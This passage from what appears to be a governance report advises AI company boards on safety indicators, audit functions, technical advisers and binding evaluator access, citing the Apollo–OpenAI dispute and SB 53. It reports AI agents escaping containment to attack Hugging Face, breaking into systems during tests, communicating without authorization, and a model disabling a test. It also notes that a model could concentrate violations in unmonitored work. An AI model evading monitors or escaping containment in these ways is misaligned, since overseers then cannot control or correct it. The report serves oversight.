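Each indicator needs a threshold, a named manager and an agreed response. For example, if the oldest open alert is more than three days old, the company might have to stop launching new agents until reviewers catch up.

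Time to review should be measured until someone with the power to act makes a decision. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress cites OpenAI's acknowledgment that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorization in late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of what it saw. If the measurement had ended when the team first looked, the time to review would have seemed excellent. The age of the oldest open alert also matters, because a median calculated from closed alerts leaves out the ones nobody has read.

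The indicator "days from evaluation to use" must measure the time between testing and using the same version of a model. In the invented entry D-0212, staff tested only an earlier checkpoint, so the correct value is "not tested", however recent that test was. A very large number of days is also a warning, because the model may have gained new tools or permissions since the test.

### A better percentage and a worse result

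Suppose the monitored share of agent activity rises from 92 to 97 percent in a year when agents become much busier. The line on the board's chart goes up, but the risk may also have grown, because the total amount of unmonitored activity could have increased.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 10 million | 40 million |
| Monitored share | 92% | 97% |
| Monitored actions | 9.2 million | 38.8 million |
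| Unmonitored actions | 0.8 million | 1.2 million |

The number of unmonitored actions rose by half, even though their share of all actions fell from 8 to 3 percent, because total actions quadrupled. To keep the number the same, the company would have had to cut the share to 2 percent by monitoring 98 percent of actions. Directors should therefore get the count as well as the percentage.

Better monitoring also gives reviewers more work. If monitors flag one action in 10,000, alerts rise from 920 to 3,880. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 970 hours instead of 230. If a company pays for the monitors but not the reviewers, its time to review will soon increase.

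Directors also need to read the monitored share alongside the detection rate. If monitors cover 97 percent of actions and catch 80 percent of planted violations, they would catch about 78 percent of real ones, assuming real violations resemble the planted ones and are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. A model that can distinguish unmonitored work could concentrate its violations there, and monitors could then catch a much smaller share.

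The most dangerous error in an indicator is omitting part of what it should count. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A figure for the share of customers' chats filtered could have stayed near 100 percent throughout.

Something similar happened when Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered that set, which contained a fourth incident, while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. After the first search, Anthropic could have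 truthfully reported that it had scanned every transcript on its list, but that would not have revealed that the list was incomplete.

To guard against this, someone outside the monitoring team should build the total from computing or billing records. Directors should also question vague words. For example, Anthropic says it has extended after-the-fact monitoring to "most" other internal use of its frontier agents. A director should ask what share that is, how many actions fall outside it, and whether any of those actions can change training code.

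### How companies could game a measure of capability

A limit on AI capability gives a company a reason to make its model look less capable, as a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows. People often game other indicators in the opposite direction, by making their work look better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to help set common limits on their models. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

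loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses its own internal source code as the test text, and that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that the measure has held up well while many other tests became obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate to be one of several tracking measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

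Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with a paper. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the details.

First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's measure of overall capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

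Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. For example, if the company held back some computer code until after pretraining, the model would predict code badly when the company measured the loss but would write code well by the time staff used it.

A limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

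Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would miss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for closed models, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit left later training as one of the few ways to improve. A common limit would also need a common test, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

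Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Directors can likewise pair each of their own indicators with a measure that gets worse when someone games the indicator. Staff can shorten review times by closing alerts unread, so a second person should check a random sample of closed alerts. Staff can also make fewer fixes count as overdue by moving deadlines, so the formula uses the original deadlines. Managers whose bonuses depend on an indicator should not calculate it.

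### When directors need an argument instead

Cotra points out that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so higher capability no longer shows up in the scores.

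Rates can also hide a single important event. If a model switches off one test in a quarter with 40 million actions, the rate is 0.025 per million, which looks negligible. Sometimes experts have the figures and still can't determine what they mean, as METR found when it assessed research speed at Anthropic.

In these cases the board should get a page of prose describing what happened, the two most likely explanations, what the company would do under each, and what evidence would decide between them. As in the decision record, anyone who disagrees should write their own paragraph. For the disabled test, the project lead might write that the test was faulty, and the safety liaison might write that the model had learned to remove obstacles. The directors could then keep the model away from its successor's code until an experiment had shown which explanation was right.

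Written explanations carry their own risk, because a manager with a bad figure may prefer to explain it at length. Directors should therefore keep every indicator from the previous report until they have agreed on a replacement and seen both figures side by side for two quarters, even when the company says the old indicator has become misleading.

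## Giving the board its own technical advisers

A director who reads two explanations of the disabled test still has to decide which is more plausible, and few directors can do that alone. A board that meets six times a year and spends an hour on safety each time discusses the subject for six hours a year. Most directors could not judge whether a test used enough attempts or the right version of a model, and the people who could tell them usually work for the managers whose claim is in question.

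### Four arrangements

A board can elect a director with technical expertise, retain a standing adviser, set up an internal audit function, or hire an outside firm to answer one question. The table lists suggested terms for each.

| | Expert director | Standing adviser | Internal audit | Outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Whoever elects the board | The board's safety committee | The board picks the head, who hires the rest | The safety committee |
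| Who pays | The company, at the same rate as other directors | The company; the committee sets the amount | The company, from a budget the board approves | The company; the committee agrees a fixed fee |
| Clearance | Board papers, plus restricted projects on site | The same as a safety liaison's, but for every project | Varies by auditor | Only what the question requires |
| What it may inspect | Anything the board may see | Evaluations, transcripts, logs and decision entries | Anything in the yearly audit plan | What the contract lists |
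| How it reports without managers | In sessions for directors who aren't managers | At the start of every committee meeting | The head meets the committee alone each quarter | In a private session after delivering its report |

An expert director can ask a follow-up question in the meeting and vote based on the answer, but has no time to read hundreds of transcripts. A standing adviser has time to read them but can't vote. Internal auditors are best at checking whether controls work day to day. An outside firm is useful when directors and managers disagree about one claim, although a firm new to the company may need weeks of vetting before it can start. A board that can afford only one of these should probably choose the standing adviser, who could also serve as the technical reader for the board's logs and decision record.

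### The internal audit proposal

Internal auditors, who are common in banks and listed companies, check whether the organization's controls work and report to the board. The European Union's code of practice requires AI companies to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues examined how internal auditors could do it.

The proposal divides audits into three levels:

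- **Model:** whether tests measure dangerous capabilities accurately and filters block harmful answers. This is the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, goes out of date fastest and can hold up releases.
- **System:** whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice. The results last longer, but they don't show how dangerous the model is.
- **Governance:** whether the right people make decisions with the right information. These audits are the cheapest and their results last longest, but good paperwork can hide bad practice. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet staff had left a known flaw unpatched.

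A chief audit executive proposes a yearly plan, and the board approves it. The sample plan sets aside 100 days of work, or four weeks for five auditors, to check the company's tests of hacking ability. Companies in other industries usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. That is too slow for AI companies, which release a major model about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. They suggest adding reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, though these would still take about half the time between releases.

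#### Access against security

Under auditing standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI company, that could include weights and training methods, so every auditor would be another person a thief could target. Auditors employed by the company can work inside its existing security, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Auditors from an outside firm look more independent, but the company must either share secrets with them or limit what they can check.

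The researchers favor having the company employ the chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular audits. General auditors would read policies and personnel or finance records on ordinary company systems. Technical auditors would use a controlled room to examine weights and records of attacks on the model. If even that seems too risky, the chief audit executive alone could examine the evidence and confirm the facts for the specialists.

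This last option protects secrets well, but the specialists would be relying on one employee's word. Their names would make the report more credible, even though they would add little checking. The board should reserve the option for things like training methods, and the report should list the conclusions that depend on the employee's word.

A company setting up an audit team can also start with outsiders and bring the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, then shared the work with a provider, and by 2024 did most of it itself. An AI company could do the same, but it would expose the most secrets to outsiders at the start, when it knew them least.

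### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented example of a board body with power over releases. At first, its members included chief executive Sam Altman, and it made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By November 2025, it had four members, was led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and could halt a release (Fortune, 2025).

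An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the committee's current powers. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend all meetings of that company's board and receives everything that board is told about safety. This is a strong right, but if managers keep something from the company's board, the chair doesn't automatically receive it either.

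The agreement also lets the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, call on the company's staff, models and research. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. That would help a committee get a test run, but the company's employees would still run it. The agreement has no provision for the committee to hire its own advisers. It does let the attorney general hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review certain major transactions. The Foundation could surely afford advisers for its committee too, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

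The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. *Not For Private Gain*, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this in its September update (Not For Private Gain (2026)). The coalition found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has dedicated staff, though OpenAI may have provided some without announcing it. OpenAI has not said how it defines the "safety and security" decisions that need the committee's approval, or whether the committee knew, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, about earlier failures to contain them.

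In September 2026, the committee gained a second technical expert, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing center, but he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI, so the center loses his expertise in that work. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board.

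In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he hopes to provide "expertise and assistance" and that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. A director with those views will probably question a reassuring score, but he will still need someone to check the answers he gets.

Anthropic relies more on people with general governance experience. Its board has seven seats, four of them filled by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial interest in the company. One of those four seats was vacant in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's three directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic emphasizes that Narasimhan has helped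 get more than 35 medicines developed and approved. That experience is useful for judging evidence of safety, but it doesn't teach anyone how to read a model evaluation.

The director best equipped to question an evaluation is probably Amodei, an AI researcher, but he is also the chief executive. The trust recently added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the trustees may hire experts at Anthropic's expense.

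### Audit committees and nuclear review boards

US law already lets one kind of board committee hire its own advisers. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 covers the audit committees of listed companies, whose members can't be managers or take consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire lawyers and any other advisers it considers necessary for its duties. The company must pay them, and the committee decides how much is appropriate, so a finance chief who dislikes the committee's questions can't block an adviser by refusing the budget.

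An AI company's board could copy this wording into its safety committee's charter, but it would also need to add a right of access. An accountant can do a lot with ledgers and bank statements, but a safety adviser may need to examine a restricted model, and funding alone won't give the adviser access to it. Directors can also choose among many accounting firms that work to settled standards, whereas few people can evaluate a frontier model, and they often disagree about how to do it.

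The law covers an audit committee's own duties, which mainly concern accounts. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public. If it does, its audit committee will have a legal right to advisers, while the Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release, will have only the rights its charter and contracts provide.

Operators of US nuclear plants use safety review boards, which usually include experienced people from outside the company. A 1976 industry standard calls for at least five members, with only a minority from the plant's own operating staff, and at least two meetings a year. Members review changes to the plant, rule violations and unusual events. They typically spend a few days on site, talk to staff and report to senior managers.

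Outsiders who have worked at several plants can recognize a bad habit that everyone at one plant has come to accept. AI companies would find it harder to bring in such outsiders, because the companies are direct rivals and worry about know-how leaking between them. A board that visited twice a year would also miss most models. These boards usually advise the managers who run the plants, so an AI company would have to change whom the board reports to. Davis-Besse had such a board, and the corrosion there still continued for years.

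### Testing one claim

Suppose the head of research tells the board that checkpoint 58 of the hypothetical thirty-person project is below the company's danger threshold for hacking. Much like the top tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the threshold is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Staff can't measure this ability directly, so they test the model on 50 hacking tasks and treat a score of 30 percent as a warning. Checkpoint 58 solved nine, or 18 percent.

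On day 1, the chair of the safety committee asks the board's standing adviser whether the evidence shows that checkpoint 58 is below the threshold. This question is narrower than whether the model is safe, and the adviser can answer it in two weeks. The request lists the test settings, all 50 transcripts, the model's fingerprint and any earlier runs that staff discarded, and the head of research gets a copy.

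By day 3, the adviser has confirmed that staff tested the right version. But with only 50 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 31 percent, so the score can't quite rule out a true success rate above the warning level.

The adviser then reads the 41 failures on site. In 12 of them, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit staff had set on how much text it could produce, to save money. The adviser asks staff to rerun those 12 tasks with ten times the limit, and watches. The model solves seven, bringing its total to 16 out of 50, or 32 percent. To see how much a second try helps by itself, the adviser has staff rerun the other 29 failures under the old limit. The model solves only one, so luck explains little of the improvement.

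On day 9, managers get a draft and one day to correct factual errors. The head of research replies that few attackers would pay for such long attempts. The adviser includes this objection and notes that the longest attempt cost $400.

The final report is one page long. It says that the evidence doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold. It gives both scores, explains the text limit and recommends a test on a realistic network, but leaves out the tasks and the model's methods of attack. The adviser presents it to the committee for half an hour without managers present, and then the head of research joins them to respond.

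The directors now have to decide how to act on an uncertain result. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also says it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If this board does the same, it will require the stronger safeguards until the new test is finished.

Managers sometimes reach this kind of conclusion themselves. OpenAI first said that its Astra model might meet the critical threshold for hacking abilities, and after more tests, its *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that the model did. An adviser is most useful when managers would rather stop testing after the first reassuring result.

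### Duplication, secrecy and dependence

The adviser should check only a few of the safety team's important claims each quarter and leave the rest to the team. Managers may object that this repeats the team's work, but some repetition is the purpose, as with any audit. The adviser can also tell directors whether the team still has the people to do its job. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An adviser could ask who ran the last set of tests and who will run the next, so that directors don't have to rely on newspapers to settle the question.

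Safety staff may welcome the adviser too. After OpenAI dismissed them, three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote directly to the Safety and Security Committee and other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has left former colleagues afraid to speak. They aren't neutral, because they are describing their own dismissals. The committee can't check their claim by asking managers, but an adviser who regularly meets safety staff alone could.

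Every adviser is one more person who knows secrets, and security staff will object to that. Two advisers would bring the thirty-person project to 32 people. This is a real drawback, but the advisers don't need access to the weights. They can start with the embedded evaluators' unredacted reports and enter a project only if those reports leave a question open.

The hardest objection to answer is that advisers would depend on management. They would rely on managers for a badge, a desk and most of the evidence, and may hope for a job or another contract. The usual conflict-of-interest rules apply, and a single fixed term of about three years would remove the temptation to please people in order to stay. The committee alone should decide on advisers' pay and dismissal. Advisers should choose which transcripts to read, as in the hacking case, because managers who picked the sample might have left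 out the 12 unfinished attempts.

Directors can also come to depend too much on the adviser, and they are no better at spotting the adviser's mistakes than the managers' mistakes. Once a year, the committee could ask an outside firm a question the adviser has already answered, without showing it the answer. If the two disagree, each should tell the directors what evidence would change their mind.

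## Making access hard to withdraw

Someone at the company can stop evaluators and advisers from doing their work by switching off their badges. Access is guaranteed when the people being checked can't end it by themselves and the company loses something if it ends it anyway.

### Five ways to promise access

The table starts with the promises that managers can most easily undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it | What happens on a breach |
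|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The chief executive, at any time | In practice, nobody | Criticism |
| Contract | Managers, when it expires or under its exit terms | The evaluator, in court or arbitration | Usually a payment for losses |
| Board resolution or bylaw | A majority of directors; some bylaws also need a vote of the owners | Directors, and sometimes owners | Managers may lose their jobs |
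| Condition of a government contract or license | The agency | The agency | Lost sales, or a suspended license |
| Statute | Lawmakers | A regulator or attorney general | Fines or court orders |

Pledges do little to bind a company. In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access", but two months later OpenAI announced much narrower programs. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, is also a pledge, and Mowshowitz finds it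 plausible that OpenAI's narrow pilots satisfy it.

A contract lets the evaluator sue if the company withdraws access, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a four-month assessment. Courts also usually award money to cover the evaluator's losses, and an unpaid evaluator such as Transluce loses very little money when a company shuts it out. The contract should therefore state the remedy, such as a fixed payment or an order to restore access.

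Managers can't repeal a board resolution, but directors can at their next meeting. Boards can also use powers they already have. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it could announce that it won't approve any model whose evaluators have lost access. Not For Private Gain says the committee "supposedly" has this approval right, and announcing the rule would help show that the right is real.

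A government customer can make overseers' access a condition of its purchases. But the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier companies are small compared with what the largest of them now earn, so the threat of losing an agreement may not be enough to keep a company from withdrawing access. Making access a condition of a license is much stronger, because losing a license can force an operator to shut down, as it does for a nuclear plant. An AI company that loses one customer can keep training models. However, an agency that depends on a company's models may be reluctant to enforce either condition.

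#### How a company's own document can become binding

California's SB 53 offers a fairly easy way to turn a promise of access into a legal duty. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it works with third parties (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the one it publishes under this law, so if OpenAI wrote its evaluators' access into that framework, the state could enforce it.

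The rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine is modest, at less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The company also writes the framework and can revise it.

SB 53 does give staff one right that managers can't remove by contract. California employees who assess or manage risk may tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients, so it probably wouldn't protect an engineer who showed Apollo Research her note about a disabled test.

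### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreement with Apollo Research on November 16, 2026. By December 4, the two were arguing in public about what the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the entire assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training", as Faisal reports. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued.

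Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the agreed claims. Apollo had accepted the pilot knowing it was limited. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

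OpenAI's published terms support Apollo's reading. In them, OpenAI promises models in the plural, both public and unreleased, along with evaluation results and monitoring systems. One of the four claims Apollo is to assess also concerns internal use, which nobody can check from training records alone.

In OpenAI's defense, the assessment has two stages, and Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to begin with part of one model's training and widen the access later. But the published list describes the first stage, and Chen's reply, as Faisal quotes it, doesn't explain what access OpenAI had in mind. If Meinke described OpenAI's position accurately, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced. Otherwise, OpenAI could have ended much of the argument by publishing the list of models.

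More precise terms would have left much less to argue about.

| Published term | What it leaves open | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| "Selected" models and checkpoints | How many, and who selects them | A list with fingerprints, half of it chosen by Apollo |
| "Relevant" training data | Who decides what is relevant | All data from the listed runs, except a short list of protected items |
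| Two stages | When the second begins and what it adds | A start date and a separate list for each stage |
| Employee discussions | What happens when someone not on the approved list has something to say | A right to interview anyone who worked on a listed run |

NPR explains that the last term is a problem because if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint may not want to wait while managers consider the request.

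OpenAI has protocols for scoping and dispute resolution, but under its agreement with Transluce no outsider has the final say. Apollo instead used its right to publicly explain the limits of its work. That right gave it some leverage, but each public complaint reduces the goodwill an evaluator may need for its next agreement.

### Rules in force and proposed

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Access it provides | Main weakness |
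|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Independent evaluation of each new frontier model | An exception for models judged "similarly safe or safer" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | An independent audit every year | Long gaps between audits |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposed in June | A government evaluation before release and a yearly private audit | The evaluator can't stop the release |
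| Amodei's plan | Proposed in November | Evaluators inside companies, and outside testing | Congress would have to pass it |

The European Code comes closest to a legal duty to admit evaluators. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. The access may include activations, the model's reasoning and versions with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

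The Code requires deep access only "insofar as" it is compatible with the model's security. This limit is reasonable, but it has no end date, so a company could cite it for months. The duty also centers on new releases, so it would do little for an evaluator who wanted to see a model that nobody planned to release, like the one in the hypothetical thirty-person project.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). This requirement gives an outside auditor a legal reason to return every year. But if a company releases a major model every 110 days, about three could come out between audits.

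#### OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's plan

OpenAI's June blueprint would require frontier models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's close reading of the blueprint (Khan, 2026), points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

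Companies could therefore release models without a completed evaluation whenever CAISI had too few staff to meet the deadline. Suppose each evaluation takes a team 30 days, the deadline is also 30 days, and CAISI has two teams. If three companies submit models on the same day, one model will be released without a completed evaluation.

Khan also criticizes the yearly audit. It would test whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promised its evaluators very little could pass easily. It wouldn't test whether the company's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan proposes that companies file an unredacted report with a regulator and that someone be appointed to rule on contested redactions.

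The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan's main worry is that state laws would end before federal rules are ready. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop its evaluation methods, and companies could face neither set of rules in between. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until a working federal one replaces it.

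Amodei's November plan goes further than the blueprint. It would require evaluators inside frontier companies, along with outside testing and risk assessments, and would let the government block risky training. A company that shut out its evaluators might then lose permission to train, which would hurt far more than a $1 million fine.

Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) dates from July 2026, but a bill gives evaluators no right of access unless it becomes law.

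### Clauses that make withdrawal costly

While these laws are pending, companies and evaluators can write better agreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate problems. Four further clauses would make it harder for a company to back out.

#### Automatic public notice

The evaluator would publish a short signed statement every Monday confirming that it still has each kind of access in the agreement. If a statement were missing or changed, readers would know that something had happened without relying on an announcement that the company could delay. The evaluator wouldn't need to mention any project and could report only that, for example, access to training records ended on November 10 and the company gave security as the reason.

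Companies can also reduce access without formally ending it. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. The notice should therefore also cover requests unanswered for five working days and any cut in promised computing power.

#### A pause on new internal uses

While evaluators are shut out, the company can't give its models new users, tasks or permissions. Existing uses continue, and staff can still fix urgent security holes. In the thirty-person project, the model was due to start writing its successor's training code on November 18. If the company had cut off its evaluators' access on November 10, it couldn't have given the model that task until it restored their access.

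This clause gives managers a reason to settle disputes quickly. They could evade it by approving a batch of new uses the day before a pause begins, so the pause should also suspend any use approved in the previous two weeks. The pause should not apply when evaluators walk out by choice, because they could then use it to pressure the company on unrelated matters.

A pause that exists only in a contract is a promise the company can break, so the board should also adopt it, and the software that grants permissions should enforce it.

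#### A neutral arbiter

Before the work starts, both sides would choose an arbiter, and the company's security staff would vet that person. When a dispute arises, each side would submit a one-page proposal, and the arbiter would have five working days to pick one without changing it. This method, which baseball uses to settle players' salaries, discourages extreme positions because the more reasonable proposal usually wins.

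In December's dispute, OpenAI and Apollo would each have submitted a list of models and records. A list covering only one part of one model's training would probably have lost, since the published terms promised several models. A demand for every OpenAI model would also have been unlikely to win.

#### Fixed terms and secured funding

Apollo's four-month contract is only slightly longer than the usual gap between major models. An evaluator on such a short contract starts to think about renewal while writing its first report. A two-year term would cover six or seven major models, and someone other than the company's managers should decide on renewal at least six months before the term ends. The term should pause during disputes over access, so that the company gains nothing by prolonging them.

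The company should pay the evaluators' funding in advance into a separate account from which it cannot withdraw money. For a team of six costing $400,000 each per year, it would deposit $4.8 million on the first day, enough for two years. If the company shut the evaluators out, they could keep drawing on the account while they analyzed what they had already collected. The account should also cover their use of AI models, including some from other developers.

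### The case against binding rules

**Security emergencies.** If a thief steals an evaluator's password, the company has to close the account within minutes and shouldn't have to wait for an arbiter. The agreement can let security staff cut off the affected accounts at once for up to 72 hours, and the arbiter would have to approve any extension. Evaluators whose accounts were safe would keep working. The pause on new internal uses would begin immediately, even if the emergency was real. That would delay an honest company by a few days, but without the pause, a company could declare an emergency whenever evaluators asked an inconvenient question.

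A law with a rigid scope can lock in the wrong kind of access, because auditors need different access for different tasks, as Goyal and colleagues found. They also note that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A duty limited to models above that threshold would miss them.

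Lawmakers can reduce this problem by writing the purpose into the statute and leaving the details to an agency. For example, the law could guarantee evaluators whatever access they need to test a company's safety claims, and the agency could update the list of methods and thresholds. Khan notes that a US agency can't change binding requirements at will, because it has to consult the public and give reasons. This slows updates but also makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

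Requiring audits by law could entrench weak evaluators, because companies would have to hire someone even if few firms know how to examine a frontier model. Some firms will learn to check paperwork and then lobby to keep the rules that bring them business. Khan points out that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. That may be true today, but OpenAI asks the government to evaluate them in its own blueprint. Lawmakers could start with temporary accreditation and renew it only for evaluators who find faults that a second team has planted.

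Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The concern is that large companies will write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Whether this happens depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. SB 53 already spares smaller companies its strictest requirements, and a central fund for evaluators could charge them less.

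The complaint is weaker against the access duty itself. Licensing fees and long paperwork are hardest on small firms, but letting six evaluators read existing records is about as much of a burden for the tenth company to build a frontier model as for the first. The large companies would have the most to show evaluators, because they have the most unreleased models and internal use.
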